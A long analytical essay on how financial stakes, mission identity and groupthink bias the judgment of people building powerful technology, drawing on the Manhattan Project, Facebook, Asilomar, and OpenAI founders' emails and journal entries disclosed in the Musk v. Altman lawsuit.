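Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, recalls in *Rotblat Account* Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked him, but The New York Review of Books reports that it wasn't what finally made him leave. He asked to leave when it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their project, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

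Rotblat published his account of why he left the Manhattan Project only in 1985, and he warned that it left out personal elements. His wife had been stuck in Poland, and he had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. His biographer Andrew Brown, whose argument Wellerstein summarises, believes that the British pushed him out to simplify a quarrel with Groves over foreign scientists. Rotblat also said in a 1998 interview that soon after arriving he saw how enormous the American effort was and realised that Germany was unlikely to match it. He kept working for most of a year in case the Germans found a shortcut.

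Almost nobody else left. An interviewee on Voices of the Manhattan Project says that Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, ran it in a way that kept everyone there. When Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed, they most often said they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and would join the debate after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and would consider its use once peace came. A few feared for their careers. Those who waited for the test or for peace put off the question until the answer could no longer affect whether they built the bomb. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes a late interview in which Richard Feynman said that, in the race against the clock, he forgot to think about why he had joined.

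Staying at Los Alamos was not necessarily wrong. Planners expected massive loss of life if the Allies had to invade Japan, and the war in Europe wasn't quite over. On December 30, 1944, with the Allied offensive bogged down, President Roosevelt was still willing to use the bomb on Germany, according to Groves's recollection in Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*. But someone who loses her main reason for working on a project would normally stop and ask whether her remaining reasons are enough, and few people there seem to have done so.

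Germany may never have been the only reason the people in charge wanted the bomb. Byers quotes minutes from May 1943 in which a military committee discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In March 1945, Groves recorded a conversation in which he and the Under Secretary of War agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. He also said that flinching from using the bomb would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. In April, Groves wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the bomb's purpose was to win the war sooner and save American lives. He added that world peace would be much more likely if the United States kept its lead, an early version of the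 argument that power is safest in one's own hands.

The main challenge from inside the project came from its Chicago laboratory, where people had solved most of their problems and had time to talk. In a report dated June 11, a committee under the physicist James Franck argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. It warned that such an attack would lose the United States support around the world, start an arms race and damage the chances of international control. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. Byers explains that the Interim Committee, which advised the president, had already decided on June 1 to recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible.

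Franck's report then went to a panel of four scientists: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory. They replied within days that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". All four had spent years helping to build the bomb, so they weren't disinterested judges of a proposal not to drop it. The Chicago scientists had a stake too, but they had less to lose because most of their own work was finished.

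The panel's answer also depended on which alternatives anyone had developed. Wellerstein points out in *Martian perspectives* (2012) that the project's scientists worked hard to make the bombs deadlier but made no technical effort to find a way to end the war with a bloodless demonstration. A demonstration might have failed anyway, but a panel comparing a detailed plan with a mere suggestion will tend to find the suggestion unacceptable.

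Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee who had helped start the project, wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). In it, he wrote that the scientists had feared an atomic attack on America until recently, and that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. Seventy colleagues in Chicago signed the petition, but neither the president nor the Secretary of War saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

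Edward Teller, at Los Alamos, had declined to help Szilard in early July. In *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*, Teller (1945) was unusually frank about his motives. He wrote that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience" and had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, not out of duty. He argued that no agreement could outlaw such a decisive weapon and that the only hope was to get rid of war. He thought using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that the next war would be fatal.

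This is close to Nobel's theory, and it allowed Teller to do what he already wanted. He also wrote, with apparent modesty, that the accident of having built the bomb shouldn't make scientists responsible for deciding how to use it, though he had just explained why using it might be a good idea.

Copies of Teller's letter to Szilard differ in one important word. In one copy, Teller promises to "quit working" if Szilard's moral objections convince him, while Wellerstein's transcription has "keep working". "Quit" fits much better, because Teller had just written that a sense of duty could keep him out of such work. He later sometimes claimed to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima. In his memoirs, some fifty years after the letter, he conceded that Szilard had been right about scientists' special responsibility, and that scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo.

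Others shared the hope that a terrible enough weapon would end war. On August 6, 1945, on the flight back from Hiroshima, the physicist Luis Alvarez wrote to his four-year-old son that the new weapon was so much worse than earlier ones that it "may realize Nobel's dreams" (Brotherhood of the Bomb, *Notes for Chapter Eight*). The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

On April 13, 1954, at a hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance, Oppenheimer testified, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." You argue about what to do with it, he said, only after your technical success (transcript in Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). He was explaining why he had advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and dropped his objections after a much better design appeared in 1951, though people often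 quote the remark as a confession about Hiroshima. He did add that it had been the same with the atomic bomb, and that he didn't think anybody had opposed making it.

He too had a motive for giving this account. His accusers treated his opposition to the hydrogen bomb as a sign of disloyalty, so it was safer to say that he had changed his mind for technical reasons. He was also speaking nine years after the events. Still, his description fits what Rotblat had heard from his colleagues about waiting for the test. It also suggests that an interesting problem can bias people's judgment even when they don't expect to gain money or power by solving it.

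### Facebook and connecting people

Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2012 that he had built Facebook to make the world more open and connected. In June 2016 Andrew Bosworth, one of his vice-presidents, wrote an internal memo called "The Ugly", which BuzzFeed News published in March 2018. Bosworth wrote that connecting people might lead to someone's death by exposing them to bullies, or might help terrorists coordinate an attack. Facebook connected people anyway, he said, because "anything that allows us to connect more people more often is *de facto* good". He used this to justify the company's questionable growth methods, such as how it imported users' contacts.

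Gatling and Marconi ignored the evidence against their promises. Bosworth described the possible harm vividly, but if connection is good by definition, no amount of harm can count against it. The definition also suited his company, which sold advertising and earned more as it grew, and Bosworth worked on the advertising side.

When the memo came out, Bosworth said that he didn't agree with it, hadn't agreed with it when he wrote it, and had wanted to start a discussion. Zuckerberg replied that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with it, that they had never believed the ends justify the means, and that connecting people isn't enough by itself. Bosworth's explanation is plausible, since people do write provocative memos to start arguments, and such a memo is poor evidence of what its author believed. The company's actions are better evidence. Researchers and activists had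 been warning Facebook since about 2013 that people were using it to spread hatred in Myanmar. In 2018, after the army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country, Facebook accepted that it hadn't done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

None of this shows that connecting people was a bad aim. Billions of people use Facebook to keep in touch with relatives or sell furniture, and would presumably miss it. Facebook's executives had good evidence of these benefits, which may have made it easier to equate growth with benefit.

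### The pause before Asilomar

Biologists in the 1970s did stop before they had finished. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist phoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain kinds of recombinant DNA research, which joins DNA from different organisms. Scientists appear to have complied.

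About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to end the pause. They matched safety precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and ruled out a few experiments for the time being. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines the following year.

Stopping was easier for them than it would have been at Los Alamos. There was no war, the delay lasted months, and most of the laboratories relied on public money. Berg pointed out in 2008 that most of the researchers had worked in public institutions and could speak freely. They also had a selfish reason to be careful, because regulating themselves might keep legislators from regulating them.

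Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. He said they were making public policy in private. The organisers had also left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, so the meeting dealt mostly with how to do the research safely and hardly at all with who should decide whether to do it. The accidents the scientists feared didn't happen, and the government later relaxed the rules. That supports their technical judgment but doesn't answer Kennedy's objection that they had made the decision alone.

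In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents to look into it. The members, who included a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil, had no experiments waiting on the decision. After months of hearing from scientists on both sides, they recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra precautions, and the council agreed.

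## What the OpenAI founders wrote in private

Rotblat left the Manhattan Project and published his account of leaving four decades later. The private papers of OpenAI's founders came out much sooner because of a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded the company in 2015 and left in 2018, sued it in August 2024, and American courts make each side hand over relevant documents. The papers include emails among the founders and parts of a journal kept by Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president. The founders wrote them when they had very little power over AI but were already arguing about who should have it.

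### A Manhattan Project for AI

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails that the court and OpenAI have released. Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, sent Musk the earliest on May 25, 2015. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers. The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the researchers would earn "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

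Developers now make both these arguments in public, that someone will build AI anyway and that it matters who does. Altman gave no reason for thinking Google would handle AI badly, perhaps because he knew Musk already thought so. His comparison with the Manhattan Project was probably more apt than he intended, since that project also began with a fear that someone worse would build the bomb first.

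In June, Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The project would use the first general AI for "individual empowerment", because a future with distributed power seemed the safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide", meaning Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

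The plan left the hardest decisions about a technology meant for everyone to five very rich men whom Altman had picked, though a foundation does need someone to run it, and five people are safer than one. Altman suggested safeguards against conflicts of interest among the researchers but none for the five. He wanted the researchers' financial rewards to be unrelated to what they built, and he thought their manager probably shouldn't sit on the governing board. By November he was proposing a board of himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, plus two outsiders whom the three would choose by majority vote. The board would have to consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

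The founders' ideals were also useful to them. Brockman told Musk that he wanted the public to talk about humanity winning rather than any one company, which he called the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was "to attract top talent". In January 2016, someone warned Musk that making AI open source could be dangerous. Sutskever replied that it would be fine to stop sharing the science later, but sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes".

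The founders could sincerely hold these ideals and also use them to recruit. But as long as openness attracted researchers, they didn't have to find out how much they would give up for it. By 2022 Altman had a different use for openness. In an email that October, reproduced in Willison (2026), he told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a small language model that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Users would still have gained a free model, but the plan was to keep competitors out, which fits poorly with his public case for spreading power.

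### Fear of someone else's control

Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis's AI laboratory, in 2014. Musk wrote to Brockman in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if the laboratory won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April, an aide passed on a journalist's question, and Musk replied that they had created OpenAI because AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person".

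In their emails, the founders wrote a good deal about DeepMind's talent and computing power, and hardly anything about what Hassabis meant to do with them. Their fear may have rested on good reasons that they didn't bother to write down. But they also wanted OpenAI to become an ambitious competitor with a lot of computers.

By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided that OpenAI needed far more money. Sutskever told Musk and Brockman in July that it should go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that somebody could probably build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. Brockman reported the next day that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer. In August, OpenAI's software beat top professionals at the video game Dota 2, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step. The founders began negotiating over a for-profit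 company.

Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and acted as his go-between with OpenAI, sent him a summary of Brockman's and Sutskever's concerns on August 28. As she understood it, they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. She thought they would accept Musk having nearly full control for two or three years if he put in five to ten hours a week. Musk answered seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company.

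The talks continued anyway. According to Local News Matters, Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk a bare majority of the shares and taking 11% each. On September 13, Musk described a board on which he would appoint four directors and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but this would "change quickly" as the board grew to twelve or sixteen members. With sixteen, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, the least he said he was comfortable with. He wrote that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had invited onto the board was against them.

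This limit on Musk's control depended on the board growing. Under his plan, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two members of a seven-person board could block a newcomer. Musk would have appointed four of the seven, and could have kept his majority by having them block new directors. The founders could have blocked people too, but if the two sides had failed to agree on anyone, the board would have stayed at seven with Musk's appointees in the majority.

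### "Honest Thoughts"

Musk had a company registered for the purpose on September 15, according to OpenAI (2024), and Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted his terms. On September 20 they sent him and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", which appears as a court exhibit in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. The day before, while considering their final commitment, they had realised they were making a mistake.

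They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They feared that as the company approached AGI he would decide to keep control "despite current intent to the contrary". They argued that a person can sincerely plan to give up power and later change his mind, and that it was a bad idea to adopt a structure that let anyone become a dictator "if [he] chose to" when a safer one was available.

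Musk had apparently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because a company that was really on track to build AGI would matter more than any individual in it. This is a good point, and it applies to any developer that relies on the threat of staff resignations to restrain its leaders. The threat is strongest early on, when the company can't do without those staff, and weakest when the company has the most power.

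They also criticized themselves, writing that they had been careless about what control would mean for the world and had not seriously considered the implications of success "because it seemed so hubristic." Modesty, which people usually think of as a protection against the abuse of power, had stopped them from asking who would be in charge if their project worked, because asking meant assuming that it would.

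But in his July email, Sutskever had written that in as little as four years OpenAI could be running experiments so large that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He thought that with enough funding, they had a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI was created. So the founders took the prospect of success much more seriously when deciding how many chips to buy than when deciding how to divide the votes. Motivated reasoning could produce this pattern, because believing in success helped them ask for money, while thinking about its consequences threatened a deal they wanted. The pattern may also just reflect their experience as engineers, who thought about chips every day but had not thought about corporate governance before that summer.

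They also admitted that they had let the idea of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, which was why they hadn't pressed Musk on control. "We thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" they wrote. They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. Developers rarely describe their own bias so plainly, and name the financial incentive that caused it, while a decision is still open.

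The email doesn't quite fit Zilis's August note, though. If Brockman and Sutskever had told her that one-person control was out of the question, they had already considered the issue. Three weeks later they were close to signing a deal that allowed such control. Perhaps Musk's promise that his control would change quickly had reassured them, or perhaps they wanted the deal enough to stop asking. In either case, the money doesn't seem to have led them to believe that Musk's control was safe. They knew the objection and didn't raise it, much like the people in the dividing experiment who could have clicked the button and didn't.

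They also had something to gain by objecting. Around this time, Brockman wrote in his journal that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In the email, they offered to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire, which counts against self-interest as their motive, although nobody accepted the offer. Their argument about structure is sound regardless of what they stood to gain, and Musk could have answered it by agreeing to a binding limit.

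Brockman and Sutskever also criticized Altman. They credited him with holding firm on control when they were ready to avoid the question, but they couldn't understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him, because his "stated reasons have changed". They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Someone whose reasons keep changing while his conclusion stays the same may well have started from the conclusion, but he may also have been answering a different objection each time.

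Musk replied nine minutes later. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote, and told them to start something on their own or continue as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Neither Musk nor Altman answered the argument about control. Altman told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, and that he needed ten days away to think.

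Altman had warned Musk about Google, Musk had warned the others about DeepMind, and Brockman and Sutskever were now warning Musk about himself. The warnings were reasonable because nobody should have sole control of AGI. But each warning was about somebody else, which resembles the bias blind spot. Brockman and Sutskever were a partial exception because they listed their own failings. Even they asked only how the four founders should share control, not whether people outside the company should have a say.

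### Two readings of Brockman's journal

Brockman has kept a journal since 2010 to think through decisions. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted from it in January 2026 when she sent Musk's case to trial (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). In an entry she dates to September 2017, Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. He then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

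Local News Matters dates the question about money to August. If Brockman wrote it before the "Honest Thoughts" email, the email could be his attempt to correct a motive he had noticed in himself. If he wrote it afterwards, admitting to the motive hadn't made it go away. His remark about accepting Musk's terms suggests that the negotiation was still going on when he wrote the question.

The most disputed entries are from November 6, when Brockman, Sutskever and Altman were deciding what to do after the negotiation failed. The entries mention a "b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. Musk's lawyers quoted short passages in a court filing, and OpenAI replied with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026).

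| What the notes contain | Musk's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, in a September call, wants "essentially philanthropic endeavor" | He insisted that OpenAI remain philanthropic | In the same sentence, he proposed moving from a nonprofit to a "B-corp or C-corp or something" |
| "we truly want the b-corp" | His co-founders had a secret plan | It was a preference that Musk knew about, and Sutskever said he could be happy in a nonprofit |
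| If they committed to the nonprofit and then formed a b-corp, "it was a lie" | They worried about concealing their plans | They thought it would be deceptive to accept Musk's terms, so they didn't accept them |
| Taking the nonprofit from Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt" | They knew that what they were planning was wrong | They decided against removing him and kept trying to work with him |

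OpenAI's reading of the September call is better. Musk's lawyers left out the half of the sentence in which he proposed a for-profit company, and that half changes the meaning. OpenAI's explanation of the "lie" is also natural. The writer said he couldn't say something because it would turn out to be a lie, so he seems to have been trying not to lie.

OpenAI denies only that anyone falsely told Musk they had accepted his terms, which is narrower than Musk's accusation. But Brockman had told Zilis in September that he would like to continue with the nonprofit, and his November notes record that he and Sutskever told Musk they wanted to raise money for it. In the same notes he wrote that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". At that stage the judge had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk. She thought a jury could read the notes as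 showing an intention to deceive, but she did not find that Brockman had deceived anyone.

Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI's reply also didn't address the question about the billion dollars. A few days after the November meeting, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that perhaps they should switch to a for-profit. Brockman wrote both the passages that OpenAI chose, which were mostly about the mission, and the ones that Musk chose, which were mostly about money.

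The "morally bankrupt" entry may be the most useful for showing how beliefs change. In November 2017, Brockman thought it would be wrong to convert the nonprofit without Musk. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, and it later moved nearly all of its staff and intellectual property there. Musk had left the board by then, and Altman had sent him the proposed terms and a draft of the announcement. Brockman could fairly think these facts made the difference, since forming a company after someone has resigned isn't the same as pushing him out first. He could also have found a distinction because he needed one. The journal records his objection but not why he dropped it, or whether he thought it still applied.

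### The moral high ground

Nearly everyone involved agreed that donations would not be enough to build AGI. This belief suited them all, since Brockman and Sutskever would own shares in a for-profit company, and Musk would own most of the shares or, failing that, could bring OpenAI into Tesla. The belief was probably also true. Zilis recorded in September 2017 that Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. OpenAI has since raised many billions from investors. But the need for capital didn't determine who should control the company or how much of it the founders should own.

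Musk drew a convenient conclusion from a sound argument about OpenAI's funding. On January 31, 2018, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI couldn't keep up with Google on its existing funding. He thought the most promising option was to attach OpenAI to Tesla as its "cash cow". Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever as "exactly right" and called Tesla the only path with any hope. Both men were right that OpenAI needed more money, but Musk was wrong that only Tesla could provide it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and agreed to invest another $10 billion in 2023.

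Brockman wrote to Musk the same day that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it they should try their best to remain a nonprofit. Musk had used the same phrase in the September call, when he said they had to tell the story of becoming a for-profit without losing the moral high ground. A person can value a good reputation because it is useful and also want to deserve it, but someone who thinks of morality partly as a tool may start to ask how a decision will look instead of whether it is right.

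In the same email, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad outline, within three years. This is one of the few beliefs in these papers that later events have clearly tested, and it was wrong. More than eight years later, Pachocki is still warning that no company has solved safety well enough. Brockman made the forecast in a pitch to a donor, and it supported the claim that OpenAI should expand.

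Musk left the board in February. Within weeks, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott, who had no shares in OpenAI to protect, saw the objection immediately, but Microsoft later invested anyway.

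### What the founders said in court

At the trial in the spring of 2026, Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he hadn't given the nonprofit everything above the first billion. Brockman defended the stake by citing the "blood, sweat, and tears" he had put into the company, and testified that his financial interests still came second to its mission, as *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports. He said the question in his journal about a billion dollars expressed "a frustration, not a plan".

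He had been more specific in an earlier deposition. *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that he called becoming a billionaire a secondary motivation but said "it definitely mattered". He also admitted that he had never given OpenAI the $100,000 he mentioned when asking others for donations.

The size of the stake is weak evidence about his motives in 2017, because nobody knew then what OpenAI would be worth. His own description is better evidence, and it is believable because most people who take a well-paid job they care about would say something similar. But a secondary motive can still affect a person's judgment, as the lawsuit experiments suggest, and the admission about equity in "Honest Thoughts" is a real example.

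Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk said he wanted that control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract to that effect. Altman also testified that when the others asked what would happen if Musk died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children." DW adds that, according to Altman, Musk at first wanted 90% of the shares and later settled for a majority. In January, OpenAI had given a similar account of the succession talk. It also wrote that Musk wanted full control because he had been burned by not having it in the past, and that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars.

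These recollections date from almost nine years after the events and come from people Musk was suing. But Zilis's note and Musk's own description of the board support the general point that the founders wanted a guaranteed end to his control and that he hadn't offered one. Musk also had a case for a large share, since he was OpenAI's biggest donor and had given about $38 million in all.

Altman told the jury that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). This is a good principle because it doesn't require anyone to judge a leader's character. It applies to Altman too, whose board dismissed him in 2023 and reinstated him within five days. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so." Nearly any chief executive would say that, honest or not, so his answer is less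 useful than the principle.

### The verdict

On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. He had three years to sue over the first claim and two over the second, and the jury decided that his time had run out before August 2024.

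The jury therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise, deceived Musk or betrayed the nonprofit's purpose. It also didn't rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

Both sides claimed more than this afterwards. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jury had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts", according to Daily Journal. Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality", which is roughly right, but he also said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, The American Bazaar reports. He said he would appeal. The finding implies that Musk knew, or should have known, about OpenAI's change of direction well before he sued. That makes it harder to argue that OpenAI hid the change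 for years, but it doesn't settle whether anyone misled him in 2017.

### How far to trust these papers

Both sides released these documents to win an argument. Musk's lawyers cut a sentence in half, and OpenAI printed longer extracts with gaps. Many of the emails have blacked-out passages. Even complete copies can differ. In OpenAI's 2024 version, Altman declares his enthusiasm for the nonprofit in the same minute as Musk's angry reply, but in the court exhibit he does so the next morning. The discrepancy is minor, but it is a reason to check small details before building an argument on them.

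Private notes also record thoughts that their writer may have dropped an hour later. Cohen reports in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* that Brockman wrote hundreds of pages for no audience but himself, in a style he calls "chain of thought". On November 6 he wrote that he wanted Musk out, that he and his colleagues had a "great position of power", that he wasn't feeling so great about all of this, and that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit. A lawyer can pick any of these as what he really thought. Since he didn't expect anyone to read the notes, they are good evidence that he had these thoughts, but much weaker evidence of which ones motivated his actions.

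The founders wrote the emails to persuade one another, so even the confessions in "Honest Thoughts" may have been partly tactical, since admitting one's own faults makes it easier to accuse two powerful men of wanting too much control. The admissions are still worth taking seriously because they were embarrassing and gave Musk a reason to distrust the people who made them.

Few comparable papers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Musk's own AI company, xAI, are public, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI's founders were more self-interested than others or just wrote more down. Judged on their papers alone, they could easily look worse than rivals who had the same thoughts but kept no journal. They were also atypical, because they were unusually willing to question one another in writing and had a co-founder with the money to sue them.

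Other executives may have learned to write less. Cohen quotes technology investors on a podcast who were amazed that Brockman had kept a journal. One joked that he was "discovery-maxxing", a reference to the legal process that exposed it. Brockman testified that he stopped writing about OpenAI in the journal in 2023. If other developers avoid keeping such records, outsiders will have less evidence of how developers reason about their power. Developers will also find it harder to check whether they have abandoned a principle, because they will have to rely on memory.

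## How a company turns one person's bias into a shared belief

OpenAI's founders could settle who should control the company in a few emails. Frontier developers now have thousands of employees, most of whom had no say in who controls their company. If these employees believe the company can be trusted with its power, they may be right. But the belief can also spread because of who the company hires and who leaves, how it pays employees, how strongly they identify with its mission, and what they stand to lose by objecting.

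### Who joins and who leaves

Staff can come to agree without anyone changing their mind. Suppose the founder's company offers jobs to 1,000 equally good engineers, of whom 500 trust it with its power and 500 don't. If 40% of the believers and 10% of the doubters accept, 80% of the new staff will be believers (200 of 250). If 5% of the believers and 30% of the doubters then leave each year, believers will make up 88% of those who remain after two years.

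In this example, nearly nine in ten employees trust the company only because of who took the job and who stayed, but a newcomer may still be impressed that so many clever, well-informed colleagues agree. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on recruits choosing Anthropic for its safety practices, so the company probably attracts people who already think it is the careful one. There is nothing wrong with recruiting this way, and charities do much the same, but it makes agreement among the staff weaker evidence that the company deserves trust.

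When an employee leaves one AI company for another, the move can strengthen beliefs at both. The senior researcher Jan Leike quit OpenAI in May 2024, writing that its safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. He now works at Anthropic and signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of frontier developers. His move left OpenAI without someone who would have kept objecting and gave Anthropic's staff a colleague with first-hand reasons to think a rival was worse.

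### Shares and a shared mission

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares, at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. When the company went public in November at $83 a share, these were worth close to a quarter of a trillion dollars. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, and *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the average stake at more than $40 million. But Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million, which would leave roughly half the staff with less than that.

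An employee with $40 million in shares loses $400,000 when the price falls 1%. Far smaller stakes biased the students' judgments in the lawsuit experiments, so sums like this probably affect how employees judge a warning about their company.

Wealth can also free people to object, because an employee who can sell her shares no longer needs the salary. Shares probably discourage dissent most when she can't yet sell them, or when the company can take them away.

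A mission can have a similar effect without money. An employee who has told her family that she took the job to make AI safe may hear criticism of the company's power as criticism of her own choice. But people who join for the mission are likely to notice when the company falls short of it, as Leike did.

Developers who think of themselves as ethical can still miss ethical questions in their work. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found significant gaps between how they saw themselves and what their work was like. They had some authority to intervene on ethical grounds, but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were making. For example, an engineer who chooses which news sources an assistant relies on may think only about the quality of the sources and never about the choice's influence over users.

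### When denial is contagious

In 1972, the psychologist Irving Janis coined the term "groupthink" for a set of symptoms he saw in groups whose decisions ended in disaster, such as the planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion. The symptoms include self-censorship, pressure on dissenters and a belief in the group's own morality. Later researchers criticised his account of those episodes, but the idea survived. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou modelled mathematically when denial would spread through a group whose members all see the same bad news.

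People in Bénabou's model enjoy looking forward to a good future and suffer when they expect a bad one. When someone learns that her project is flawed, she can accept the news and stop, or explain it away, feel better for a while and carry on. Which is better for her depends on how her colleagues' denial affects her. If it makes her own prospects worse, the truth becomes more painful, so she gains more from denying it too. He calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

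Suppose five senior employees, including the founder's head of research, are working on a plan to keep the company in control of its models. Each person who works on the plan adds 20 points to the future wellbeing of all five if it is good, and subtracts 20 if it is bad. Either way, whoever does the work loses 10 points. Looking forward to an outcome, or dreading it, counts a quarter as much as the outcome itself. The five start out 80% confident that the plan is good. Then they all read a report showing that it is bad.

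If the other four accept the report, they stop work. The head of research ends up with 0 points if she stops too. If she denies the report, she loses 10 points by doing the work and another 20 from the harm it does. Even if she convinces herself completely, looking forward to 100 points is worth only 25 to her, so she ends up at −5.

If the other four deny the report, she loses 80 points from their work whatever she does. If she faces the report, she also dreads that loss, which takes away another 20 points and leaves her at −100. If she denies it, she loses 10 points doing the work, and the total harm to her rises from 80 to 100. But she is again 80% confident that the plan is good, so she expects 60 points on average, and looking forward to them adds 15, which leaves her at −95.

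| | She faces the report | She denies it |
|---|---|---|
| The other four face it | 0 | −5 |
| The other four deny it | −100 | −95 |

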